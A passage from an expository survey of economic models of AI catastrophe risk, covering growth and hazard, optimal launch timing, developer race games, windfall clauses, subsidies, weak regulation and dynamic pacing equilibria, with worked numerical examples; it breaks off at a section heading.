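Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about technology in general. They find that speeding up all technological progress usually lowers the chance that a catastrophe ever happens. Their basic model includes only state hazard, which depends on the level of technology, so faster progress means less time at each dangerous level. If the hazard never falls towards zero, a catastrophe is certain at any speed, so going faster cannot make one more likely. Stopping progress permanently also makes a catastrophe certain in this model, because even a small hazard eventually causes one if it lasts forever.

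They expect the hazard to fall because safety is a luxury good. As people get richer, extra consumption means less to them and they have more to lose by dying, so a sensible planner spends more on safety. The hazard first rises with technology and then falls, a pattern they call an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern for pollution. The outcome depends on γ, which is roughly the percentage by which the value of an extra unit of consumption falls when consumption rises by 1%. Long-term survival is possible in their model only if γ is above 1.

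In their simulation, γ is 1.5 and the hazard is now about 0.1% a year. Humanity then has a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely, and leaping ten years ahead in technology raises that chance by only 0.7 percentage points because the current hazard is small. For the same reason, delaying all technology by one year would lower it by less than a tenth of a percentage point. If the delay cut the risk from AI by even one percentage point, that benefit would easily outweigh the loss.

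A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of an earlier draft, noticed that faster growth seemed to raise the risk of extinction over the first hundred years, with the benefits coming later. Another objection was that if growth stopped, the hazard should fall almost to zero, since nobody would be inventing dangerous technologies. That would be true if most of the danger were step hazard.

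Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 paper covers this possibility with a hazard proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power ζ. Without any policy response, speed makes no difference to the total if ζ is 1, and going faster is more dangerous if ζ is above 1. If a planner responds to faster progress with more precautions, a brief acceleration can still reduce risk as long as

$$\zeta < 1 + \frac{\beta}{\gamma-1}$$

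Here β measures how strongly the hazard responds when people give up consumption for safety. With β = 2 and γ = 1.5, as in the simulation, the limit is 5. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that this assumes one precaution can protect against many experiments at once. Testing wastewater for new diseases can do this, but every laboratory needs its own safety equipment.

A 2025 version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper finds that the speed that minimises risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), this speed can be finite if hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. It stays above zero as long as there is any state hazard. This claim is weaker than saying that faster is always safer, and it is easier to reconcile with Gan's results.

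### Whether safety keeps pace

Trammell and Aschenbrenner disagree with Gan largely because they make different assumptions about whether safety progress speeds up along with capabilities. Their main results concern an acceleration of all technology, including protective technology. In Gan's model, the developer learns about safety at a constant monthly rate, so faster capability research leaves less time to learn before reaching each dangerous level of capability.

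Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which this reverses their result. The hazard is *A*/(1 + *t*)², where *A* is the level of technology and protective measures improve only with time *t*. If *A* grows as (1 + *t*)^0.5, the cumulative hazard is 2 and humanity has a 14% chance of lasting survival. If *A* grows as (1 + *t*)^1.5, the cumulative hazard is infinite and the chance is zero.

For AI, the effect of speed on risk therefore depends largely on whether automated researchers speed up safety work as much as capability work. If they do, calendar time matters less than Gan's model suggests. If safety work still depends on slow human judgement or on experience with deployed models, it will fall behind when capabilities advance rapidly. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) points out that a developer can also change the direction of its research by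 moving chips from capability to safety work. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) similarly suggests that, if transformative AI is near, a few years' head start for protective technologies could be quite valuable.

The Kuznets curve also requires a planner who notices the danger and acts. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes a case in which an AI system's values become fixed before anyone realises that growth is raising the risk, so the planner may never adopt the safety measures. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could overturn their result. A planner would have far fewer chances to correct a failure during an 18-month takeoff than over centuries of becoming richer and more careful.

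### How much risk growth is worth

Charles Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) models a planner who decides how long to run an AI that raises economic growth but carries a constant yearly chance of extinction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that Jones's model has ζ = 1, so the speed of progress up to a given level does not affect the total risk.

A simple version shows what the decision depends on. Suppose AI makes consumption *c* grow at a rate *g* and causes extinction at a rate δ. The planner runs it for *T* years and wants to maximise the chance of survival multiplied by the well-being of the survivors, *e*^(−δ*T*) *u*(*c*). The best time to stop is when

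$$\frac{u(c)}{c\,u'(c)} = \frac{g}{\delta}$$

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and extra goods benefit them less.

Suppose *g* is 10% a year, δ is 1% a year, and a year of life is now worth six years' consumption. With these values, the planner stops when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption. If γ is 1, consumption must first grow 55-fold, which takes 40 years and carries a 33% chance of extinction. With an equally dangerous technology, the planner stops after eight years with a risk of 8% if γ is 1.5, and after four and a half years with a risk of 4% if γ is 2.

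A higher γ therefore favours stopping early in Jones's model but strengthens the case for speed in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's. In Jones's model, the danger ends when the planner stops running the AI, so a rich society can keep what it has. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's, existing technology stays dangerous, and further growth funds protection. Which model applies to AI depends on how dangerous the last system would be if developers stopped there. If that system had a high state hazard, stopping would not make people safe.

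AI could also bring benefits that do not lose value as people get richer. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that Jones's planner accepts far more risk if AI also lowers death rates.

### The interests of people alive today

Longer life is the main benefit in Bostrom's own argument, which considers only people who already exist. They have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that a successful superintelligence would develop medicine that gives everyone the yearly death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, or about 1,400 more years of life. If launching it carries a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy whenever

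$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40$$

which is true for any risk below about 97%. Bostrom compares the choice to risky surgery for a fatal illness. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban, think disaster is almost certain, which could put the risk above even this threshold. The threshold also depends heavily on the medicine. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

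Comparing an immediate launch with never launching leaves out the option of waiting while safety improves. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate now, *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch and *s* the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If the risk falls by a constant proportion each year, life expectancy is highest when the launch happens as soon as the risk is down to

$$x^* = \frac{m_0-m_1}{m_0+s+\rho}$$

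Here ρ is the rate at which people discount future years of life. Using Bostrom's life expectancies and a starting risk of 50%, the best waiting times are:

| Yearly fall in risk from safety work | Best wait, no discounting | Best wait, 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.7 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 2% | None | 21.6 years |

Bostrom reports the same pattern from a wider set of cases. Without discounting, the best wait before launch is short if safety improves very fast, because the risk soon becomes low, or very slowly, because people die while the risk barely falls. Discounting lengthens the wait because it reduces the value of centuries of extra life. But if life after superintelligence were also much better, discounting could favour an earlier launch, since people would want the improvement sooner. As with Gan's model, nobody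 has measured the most important number.

Bostrom often favours moving quickly to highly capable AI and then pausing briefly before full deployment. In the main version of Gan's model, the best time to pause is the start of takeoff. A 12-month pause then, with all capability research switched to safety research, cuts the risk from 75% to 15%, and later pauses reduce it less. If safety research becomes three times as productive during takeoff and half of the early knowledge becomes obsolete, the best time to pause moves to month 9. Pausing then leaves a 27% risk, compared with 30% for a pause at the start, so getting the date exactly right matters much less than making good use of the pause.

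The choice of whose interests to count can matter more than any of these details. Bostrom leaves out people who have not been born, but notes that very long delays can be best if future generations count. He also describes a 2021 model by Damon Binder in which the only downside of waiting is the background risk to civilisation. If that risk is 0.1% a year (Trammell and Aschenbrenner's figure), AI risk starts at 50% and safety improves by 10% a year, the best wait in such a model is about 38 years, compared with about nine years if only people alive today count.

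## One-shot races: why developers cut safety to finish first

Bostrom's waiting times and Gan's pauses suit a decision-maker with no rivals. A developer that stops for a year may lose to one that carries on, so it might rush even if it would rather wait. The simplest models of this problem are one-shot games, in which each developer chooses its level of safety once and can't change it after seeing what the others do.

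Most later one-shot race models build on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each of *n* developers has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a developer down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

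A working AI is worth 1 to the developer that built it and 1 − *e* to each of the others, where *e* is called enmity, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. At *e* = 0 developers don't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A second number, µ, measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If µ is 10, dropping every precaution adds 1 point to a developer's score, but scores differ by several points, so it rarely changes the winner. If µ is 0.1, a beginner who takes no precautions beats an expert who takes them all.

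### How much safety survives

Suppose first that developers don't know anybody's capability, including their own. They are all in the same position, so in equilibrium they choose the same *s* and each wins with probability 1/*n*. To find *s*, consider a developer that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε:

1. Its score rises by ε. Capabilities are spread evenly over a range of length µ, so its chance of winning rises by ε/µ.
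2. Winning is worth *s* and losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, a difference of *es*. The expected gain is therefore ε*es*/µ.
3. With probability 1/*n* it would have won anyway, and its AI is now less likely to work. This costs ε/*n*.

In equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal, so

$$\frac{es}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n} \quad\Rightarrow\quad s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

or *s* = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. For two developers with µ = 1 and *e* = 1, safety is 1/2 and so is the risk of disaster. Each developer's expected payoff is 0.25. If both took full precautions, each would still win half the time and would expect 0.5, but either could then do better by cutting a corner.

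Now suppose each developer knows its own capability *x* but not its rivals'. A strong developer will probably win anyway, so it has more to lose from a disaster and takes more care. The same comparison of gain and cost gives

$$s(x) = \frac{x}{1+e(n-1)}$$

again with a maximum of 1.

If everyone's capability is public, only the gap Δ between the best developer and the runner-up matters. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ to the runner-up, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The runner-up has no reason to overtake if *s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, so the leader can choose safety of up to Δ/*e* and still win. At *e* = 1, a leader that is 0.1 ahead can choose safety of at most 0.1, which leaves a 90% risk of disaster.

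Averaging over all possible capabilities gives the overall risk in each case:

| Developers | Enmity | µ | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

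### Ranking the levers

When nobody knows any capabilities, safety is µ/(*en*), so halving enmity (*e*), halving the number of developers (*n*) or doubling µ would help equally. With public information and five developers at full enmity, halving enmity reduces the risk from 83% to 67%, and so does merging the five developers into two. Doing both reduces it to 42%.

Reducing enmity is less effective when capabilities are private. With two developers and µ = 1, the formula still gives a risk of about one-third as *e* approaches zero. A developer that took full care would let a weaker, more careless rival win, so it cuts safety to stay ahead, even though it would hardly mind losing to a careful one.

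Adding developers usually raises the risk, but it can also lower it. With private information, only weak developers take large risks, and a weak developer is less likely to win against more rivals. At *e* = 0.5 and µ = 5, the risk is 3% with two developers and 1.3% with five. This happens only when skill matters so much that the race is already fairly safe, so it is a poor argument for splitting up the industry.

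Armstrong and colleagues think µ depends mostly on the technology, though funders could favour lines of research in which risk-taking gains little. Enmity is easier to influence, through joint projects, shared discoveries or agreement on common aims, and mergers reduce the number of developers. The model can be used to show that halving enmity is worth about as much as removing three of five developers, but it leaves out the costs, which a funder would also need to compare.

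### Is information dangerous?

The finding that knowledge makes the race more dangerous has attracted the most attention. The table supports it when developers go from knowing nothing to knowing their own capabilities. Strong developers then use part of their advantage for safety, so scores bunch together. With two developers at *e* = 0.5, scores cover a third of the range that capabilities do, so a developer that cuts safety slightly overtakes three times as many potential rivals.

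No policy could restore that ignorance, though. In 2013 it was reasonable to say that nobody knew how hard AI was or which approach would succeed, but developers now test their own models constantly. The practical question is whether they should also know each other's capabilities. In the original model, the answer depends on µ and the level of enmity. When µ is 1, making capabilities public lowers the risk from 56% to 42% at half enmity and leaves it unchanged at full enmity. When µ is 2 and enmity is full, it raises the risk from 33% to 42%.

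The model also assumes that the highest score always wins, which gives developers a strong reason to cut safety when they are nearly level. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, allow for luck. In their two-player version, player *i* wins with probability

$$\frac{e^{mk_i}}{e^{mk_i}+e^{mk_j}}$$

where *k* is capability minus safety and the *e* here is the mathematical constant, not enmity. The number *m* measures decisiveness. At *m* = 0 the race is a coin toss, and as *m* grows the model approaches the original one.

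They find that public information is more dangerous than private information only in decisive races. With µ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, the switch comes at *m* = 6, where a player with the average capability lead of 0.48 wins about 95% of the time if both take equal care. Below *m* = 6, the benefit of discovering that a rival is far behind outweighs the danger of discovering that it is close. Luck also removes the remaining risk at very low enmity. As in the original result, players are never worse off when they don't know even their own capabilities.

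Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low in a new field, where nobody knows what will work, and high near the end of a race. If so, disclosure would help early on and could become harmful later. They illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the late 1950s, when the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and the United States built missiles quickly in response. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Their example of the opposite danger is the launch of Sputnik, which publicly revealed a close race and made the United States speed up its own satellite programme. These cases show that both mechanisms are plausible, but nobody has measured *m* for them or for AI.

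The original model is also too optimistic because it assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, whereas several AI developers may run dangerous systems at once. When the loser's safety counts as much as the winner's and enmity is full, equilibrium safety in the no-information case is half as high as in the original model. Each developer's precautions still slow it down by the same amount but give it only half as much protection.

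Publishing research findings is different from revealing how capable a developer is. In Gan's model of competing labs, the race disappears if labs immediately publish every capability finding. No lab can get ahead, and each lab's research advances every lab's models, so each bears all the danger it adds. Labs then slow to the pace they would have chosen jointly. In practice, labs publish with delays and keep some research secret, and rivals abroad can read the findings without publishing their own. All of these results also leave out developers' ability to watch each other and respond over time, which changes the case for transparency.

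### Splitting the industry

Developers in the original model don't have to spend resources on capability. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. If the same total resources are split among more firms, each firm devotes a larger share of its own to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

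When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. An invented example shows how this can be rational. Suppose the winner gains 10 if there is no catastrophe, each firm loses 10 if there is one, whether or not it took part, and the risk is 60% whoever wins. A firm that stays out while its rival races has an expected payoff of −6. If it joins and has a half chance of winning, its expected payoff is 0.5 × 0.4 × 10 − 6 = −4. Joining is therefore better, although both firms would prefer that nobody built AGI. Executives who call for regulation while spending billions on development may therefore be acting consistently.

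Extra resources always make AGI arrive sooner, but their effect on its danger reverses at the critical number of firms. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, more resources can make AGI safer when there are few firms, because each has room to work on both safety and speed. A limit on computing power could therefore make AGI more dangerous in a concentrated industry and less dangerous in a fragmented one. The limit's effect on total risk also depends on how much the delay is worth.

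Gan roughly estimates the pressure from additional competitors by calculating how much a month's delay must reduce cumulative hazard before a lab will accept it. Labs acting jointly would accept the delay for a reduction of 0.0025. With Gan's settings, a lab in a race requires about 0.05 if there are two labs, 0.083 if there are three and 0.125 if there are five. Most of the difference comes from the prize for finishing first. But Gan has no data on how much a month's lead improves a lab's chance of winning, and chose the value that makes three labs use half their computing power for capability research. The estimated pressure therefore partly follows from an assumption about how fast labs race.

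The direction of the result depends less on that choice, though it needs qualifying. If each lab's own models carry a fixed hazard, adding labs can make each one devote less computing power to capability research, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates because more labs could cause a disaster.

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that firms release AI too early when being first pays well, especially if their technologies are similar. But competition can also make firms too slow, because a firm may wait to learn from its rivals' experiments for free.

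### Cheaper chips for everyone, or for one developer

Governments influence the price of computing power, and a philanthropist can buy it for a favoured developer. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers that buy computing power and divide it between performance *p* and safety. The odds that a developer avoids causing a disaster are

$$s = A X_s^{\alpha} p^{-\theta}, \qquad p = B X_p^{\beta}$$

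Here *X*ₛ and *X*ₚ are the amounts of computing power spent on safety and performance, and *A* and *B* are constants. The exponent θ measures how much harder it is to make a more capable system safe.

If a developer doubles both amounts, its odds of avoiding disaster change by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). With α = β = 0.5 and θ = 2, the factor is 0.71, so odds of 4 to 1 become 2.8 to 1 and the chance of disaster rises from 20% to 26%. With θ = 0.5, the odds improve instead. For identical developers, a higher price of computing power therefore makes AI safer only if θ is greater than α/β. Whether a policy of making chips expensive would improve safety depends on θ, which nobody has measured for the risks that matter most.

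A large enough subsidy for one developer can almost eliminate the risk, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can use its cheap computing power for safety. A smaller subsidy may increase the risk by making the favoured developer compete harder without forcing the others out of the race. Even a large subsidy can fail if developers want powerful AI as soon as possible for its own sake, because the leader would then keep pushing performance without any competition.

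Whom to support also depends partly on how strongly safety and performance conflict. If they conflict moderately, helping the more productive developer works best, because a wider lead reduces the competitive pressure on it. If they conflict strongly, it is better to subsidise nobody. Backing the more safety-conscious developer helps when its rivals are far more complacent about how hard safety is and only the winner can cause a disaster. When the difference in attitudes is small, this support often makes things worse.

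Giving a reckless developer a comfortable lead can reduce risk more than giving a cautious one the same lead, partly because a reckless developer cuts safety heavily when it is behind, while a cautious one resists doing so. This complicates the case for funding the most responsible laboratory. Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving the model at many combinations of values, without a general proof, and the patterns don't apply to a developer that cares only about safety.

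### Safety rules that are too weak

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how a minimum safety standard can do harm in a model where two companies work in sequence instead of racing. One builds a general-purpose AI model, and a specialist then adapts it for a particular use, such as medicine. They share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the final product.

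Suppose the two companies equally split revenue of 2 per unit of safety, and each pays the square of the amount of safety it adds. Without regulation, each adds 0.5, for a total of 1. Now a regulator requires the specialist's product to reach 0.9. The first company can stop working on safety, because the specialist must then add the whole 0.9 and still earns a small profit. The first company's payoff rises from 0.75 to 0.9, while the product's safety falls from 1 to 0.9. Before the rule, the first company would have lost revenue by doing nothing, because the specialist would still have added only 0.5.

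Stricter and better-placed rules reverse the result. If the first company must reach a safety level of 0.6 and the final product must reach 1.2, each company adds 0.6. Safety rises by a fifth, and each company's payoff rises from 0.75 to 0.84. Each company wanted the other to do more, and the rules commit both to doing so. The example keeps the revenue split fixed, but in the full model the companies bargain over it.

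Laufer and colleagues find that weak rules on specialists backfire in a wide range of settings, as long as the general-purpose developer would otherwise have invested in safety and the specialist makes a profit. If the developer would have invested nothing, the rules can't reduce its investment. The result is an argument against regulating only the uses of AI, but gives no reason to avoid strong standards for developers of general-purpose models.

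### Sharing the winner's profits

A more direct way to calm a race is to make winning less valuable relative to losing. Under a windfall clause, developers promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. Bova, Müller and Harack, in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add such a promise to the original race model. If the winner donates a share τ of its profits, enmity falls to

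$$e' = e\,\frac{1-\tau}{1-\tau d}$$

where *d* measures how developers feel about the donations. At *d* = 0 they like them as much as keeping the money, and at *d* = 1 they think them as bad as a disaster.

If two developers at full enmity, with µ = 1 and public information, pledge half of the profits and *d* is 0.2, enmity falls from 1 to 0.56 and the risk of disaster falls from 67% to 45%. Each developer's expected payoff more than doubles, from 0.17 to 0.36, because the lower risk more than makes up for the smaller prize. In the same race, developers would gain from pledging everything as long as *d* is below 0.83. In a safer race, with µ = 2 and enmity of 0.5, the limit is about 0.42, so developers have more reason to pledge when the race is more dangerous.

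The clause does nothing for safety if *d* is 1, because nobody then values the winner's donations. A developer that already has a safe lead has no reason to sign, since it would give up profits without reducing risk. Its refusal does little harm in the model, because such a leader takes full precautions anyway. Bova and colleagues find that developers in close competition usually still prefer the clause to having none after they learn each other's capabilities.

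Making the promise credible is harder. The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so a single refusal blocks it. The winner might also be powerful enough to ignore the courts. The model assumes that the winner can share the prize, which is easier for a company with large profits than for a government that wants a military advantage.

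## Races over time: when rivals slow down and when they do not

Unlike the players in one-shot races, real developers watch each other and adjust. In 2026, several of them said publicly that they would rather go slower. At the World Economic Forum in January, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins with this exchange because it suggests that each company would slow down if the others did.

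In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. They said that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. In September, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, which it could take alone. Two days later, Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that the heads of other large AI companies had backed the call.

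Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could learn little about controlling powerful models from the weak ones available then. He thinks they can learn enough from today's models that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. This is a claim about how productive safety research is, which was also the most important unmeasured number in Gan's model of a single developer.

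Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, welcomed Amodei's warning about commercial races but pointed out that Amodei's own company was winning the current one, and asked whether the industry should regulate itself at all. The older objection to slowing down is that a developer that does so will lose to a rival that doesn't. Whether this happens depends on how the rival responds, so economists need models in which developers can react to each other.

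### A race against a moving safety line

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two developers who each choose a speed between 0 and 1 and can change it at any moment. A safety line, which represents alignment research and society's preparedness, rises at a fixed speed *g*, also between 0 and 1. A catastrophe cannot happen while both developers' capabilities are at or below the line. Once the more capable developer is above it, a catastrophe can happen at any time and would permanently end both developers' profits. The hazard rate may rise as that developer gets further above the line.

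Racing means developing at speed 1. Pacing means staying on the safety line, at speed *g*. A developer with capability *A*₁ and a rival at *A*₂ earns profits at the rate

$$e^{\alpha A_1 - \beta A_2}$$

The parameter α measures how much a developer's own progress raises its profits, and β measures how much its rival's progress lowers them. Because α is larger than β, both developers profit when they advance together.

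Suppose they are level and exactly on the safety line. If they pace forever, their profits grow at the rate *g*(α − β). If they race forever, profits grow faster, at α − β, until a catastrophe ends them. With a discount rate of *r*, the two futures are worth the following amounts per unit of current profit:

$$P = \frac{1}{r-g(\alpha-\beta)}, \qquad R = \frac{1}{r-(\alpha-\beta)+\lambda}$$

The effective hazard, λ, is the constant hazard rate that would make racing worth exactly as much as it is worth under the model's actual hazard. Comparing the denominators shows that joint pacing beats joint racing when

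$$\lambda > (1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$$

The left side is the danger that both developers avoid by slowing down together, and the right side is the profit growth they give up.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α = 2, β = 1, *r* = 3, *g* = 0.5 and λ = 0.9. The cutoff is then 0.5, so pacing is better, and it is worth 0.400 against 0.345 for racing. (The numbers are for illustration, and a unit of time has no particular length.)

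### Preferring to pace and choosing to pace

Both developers can prefer joint pacing and still race. Suppose one is slightly ahead, exactly on the safety line, and expects its rival to race whatever happens. If it slows to speed *g*, it gives up (1 − *g*)α of profit growth and avoids the hazard only until the rival catches up. The rival's progress reduces its profit by the same amount either way. Slowing down alone is therefore worthwhile only if λ exceeds (1 − *g*)α, which is 1.0 in the example. When both slow down, each regains (1 − *g*)β because its rival advances more slowly, and the net loss falls to 0.5.

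Fudenberg and Koh give the leader a head start of 0.1 and set the hazard at 0.9. Racing immediately is then worth 0.345 to the leader. Pacing until the rival catches up is worth 0.370 if the rival then paces too, but only 0.340 if the rival keeps racing. The leader's best choice therefore depends on what it expects the rival to do.

The two cutoffs divide the possible hazards into three regions:

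| Effective hazard | Range in the example | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1.0 | Racing and pacing are both possible |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Above 1.0 | Pacing only |

In the lowest region, each developer can guarantee itself at least the value of joint racing by racing, whatever its rival does, so neither will accept pacing, which is worth less. In the middle region, pacing can hold because each developer knows that abandoning it would start a race. Hassabis and Amodei's exchange fits this region well. If AI is in this region, an agreement could work without a court or regulator to enforce it, provided each side expected the others to keep it and could see whether they did.

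Pacing also depends on how far safety is behind at the start. Two level developers who are already above the line have to pause until safety catches up, and they remain in danger while they wait. With a constant hazard of 0.9, they would pause only if the wait carried less than about an 11% chance of catastrophe. If the chance were higher, they would race, even though they would have paced if they had started on the line. A late agreement may therefore fail between developers who would have kept an earlier one.

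Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain. With the same constant hazard, raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the cutoffs to 0.4 and 0.8, and racing is no longer an equilibrium. Safety research would then reduce risk partly by changing developers' incentives. But Fudenberg and Koh fix the speed of safety progress in advance, so developers in their model cannot increase it by moving staff or chips to safety work. They also assume that developers care only about their own lost profits. A developer that also cared about everyone else's losses would be more willing to pace.

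### What rivals can see

A developer can use a new model internally for months before releasing it. Fudenberg and Koh model this as a fixed lag *L* between developing a capability and deploying it. Rivals see only what has been deployed, so a developer that secretly starts racing can build a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before anybody reacts, and it keeps that lead even if its rival then races too.

Secrecy matters most when the danger is moderate. In the example with a constant hazard, pacing can survive a lag of up to 0.61 time units if the hazard is 0.9, but only 0.09 if it is 0.6. Above the upper cutoff of 1.0, pacing can survive any lag, because secret racing is too dangerous to be worthwhile. Below 0.5, pacing fails however short the lag is.

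Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators inside each company could shorten the lag. Amodei's plan relies on such evaluators to verify that companies keep their commitments. To shorten the lag, they would also have to let rivals know quickly that a developer had sped up. Checking safety practices and reporting privately to the company would not be enough. In the one-shot models, disclosure sometimes raised risk because developers learned that the race was close. Disclosure is more useful in races over time because developers can respond to what they learn.

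Even so, *Racing to Ruin*, which Fudenberg and Koh wrote two months earlier, describes a case in which better monitoring does harm. In that model, stopping is permanent and only advancing creates danger, so the danger ends once both developers have stopped. Each learns only after a random delay that the other has stopped. If the delay is long enough, both may race forever and make a catastrophe certain. In one example, the discount rate is 10% a year and the hazard rate is 1 a year, which means a 63% chance of catastrophe in the first year of racing. Racing forever is then an equilibrium if the average delay is more than 15 years, so monitoring can be quite slow if developers trust each other to be rational.

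This result changes when developers distrust each other. Suppose each thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival would ever stop. If the average delay is more than 28 months, both could still stop at an agreed date. If it is between 7 and 28 months, they always race, because each would rather keep going for a while to see whether the other has really stopped. If it is below 7 months, stopping first becomes worthwhile, because a rational rival would soon notice and follow.

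A regulator who made monitoring only slightly faster could therefore make matters worse, but in this example that happens only if the perceived chance that a rival is rational is between about 7% and 12%. Above that range, faster monitoring never removes the possibility of stopping. The example supports fast monitoring but is only a weak argument for secrecy.

### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

Gan calculates how much faster three rival developers would go than they would like, which Fudenberg and Koh's examples cannot show. The calculation uses the takeoff scenario and hazard equation from the earlier single-developer model. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to use for capability research and keeps that share throughout takeoff. When they race, each uses 50%, takeoff lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Under a shared rule that maximised their combined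 expected profits, each would use 0.06%, takeoff would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 6%.

Hardly anyone expects a rule that would nearly abolish capability research for more than five years. If the rule can delay the end of takeoff by no more than 12 months, the best share is 7.7%, and the risk is still 47%.

Developers in the model race for two reasons. Finishing early improves a developer's chance of winning a commercial prize at its rivals' expense. Speed also adds to a danger that all three developers share, and each counts only its own loss, a third of the total. Gan removes one reason at a time:

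| What drives developers | Research share | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize for speed and shared danger | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Prize for speed only | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Shared danger only | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the prize for speed first cuts the risk from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If each developer must first count the full cost of the danger it adds, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the prize then closes only the remaining 39% of the gap. Gan's average over both orders is 65%. The order matters because the two reasons for racing strengthen each other. A developer that ignores two-thirds of the damage gives every benefit of speed three times as much weight relative to the danger, and the prize is by far the largest benefit.

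The prize explains less of the gap if AI is less dangerous. When the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the prize accounts for 69% of the gap if it is counted first and 20% if it is counted second, an average of 44%. The conclusion that developers race mainly for the prize therefore applies to a very dangerous takeoff.

### What the fitted prize leaves out

Gan had no data on the value of a head start and chose a value that produces the 50% research share. At that value, a one-year lead multiplies a developer's odds of beating a given rival by 2.5. If it multiplied them by only 1.6, developers would spend 8% on research and the risk would be 49%. At a factor of 6, they would spend the maximum of 95%, and the risk would be 81%.

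Gan sets the size of the prize to match the assumed speed of the race, so it includes any other reason developers have to hurry, such as a belief that the danger is small. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, developers in the model would put more than half their computing power into research even without a prize for speed. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the risk were 5% to 10%. The surveys did not ask about a full-speed takeoff, but a developer that held such a view could put that much computing power into research without caring who won. Evidence about the danger might then slow it down more than a change in the prize would.

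The calibration also fails when takeoff would last less than about 13 months at full speed. A short takeoff has the same total risk in less time, so each extra month with a dangerous model in use adds more risk, while the benefit of another month of safety research hardly changes. With a nine-month takeoff, no value of a head start makes 50% the best choice. A developer whose rivals spent 50% would do better by slowing almost to a stop or by racing as fast as possible.

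If Gan keeps the original value of a head start, developers facing a nine-month takeoff spend 95% on research and finish in seven months, so they no longer settle at half speed. Removing the prize still closes about 91% of the gap, so the breakdown of the causes still holds. The nine-month case matters in practice because it is the shortest of the AI Futures Model's median forecasts.

### More developers, open publication and the White House Accord

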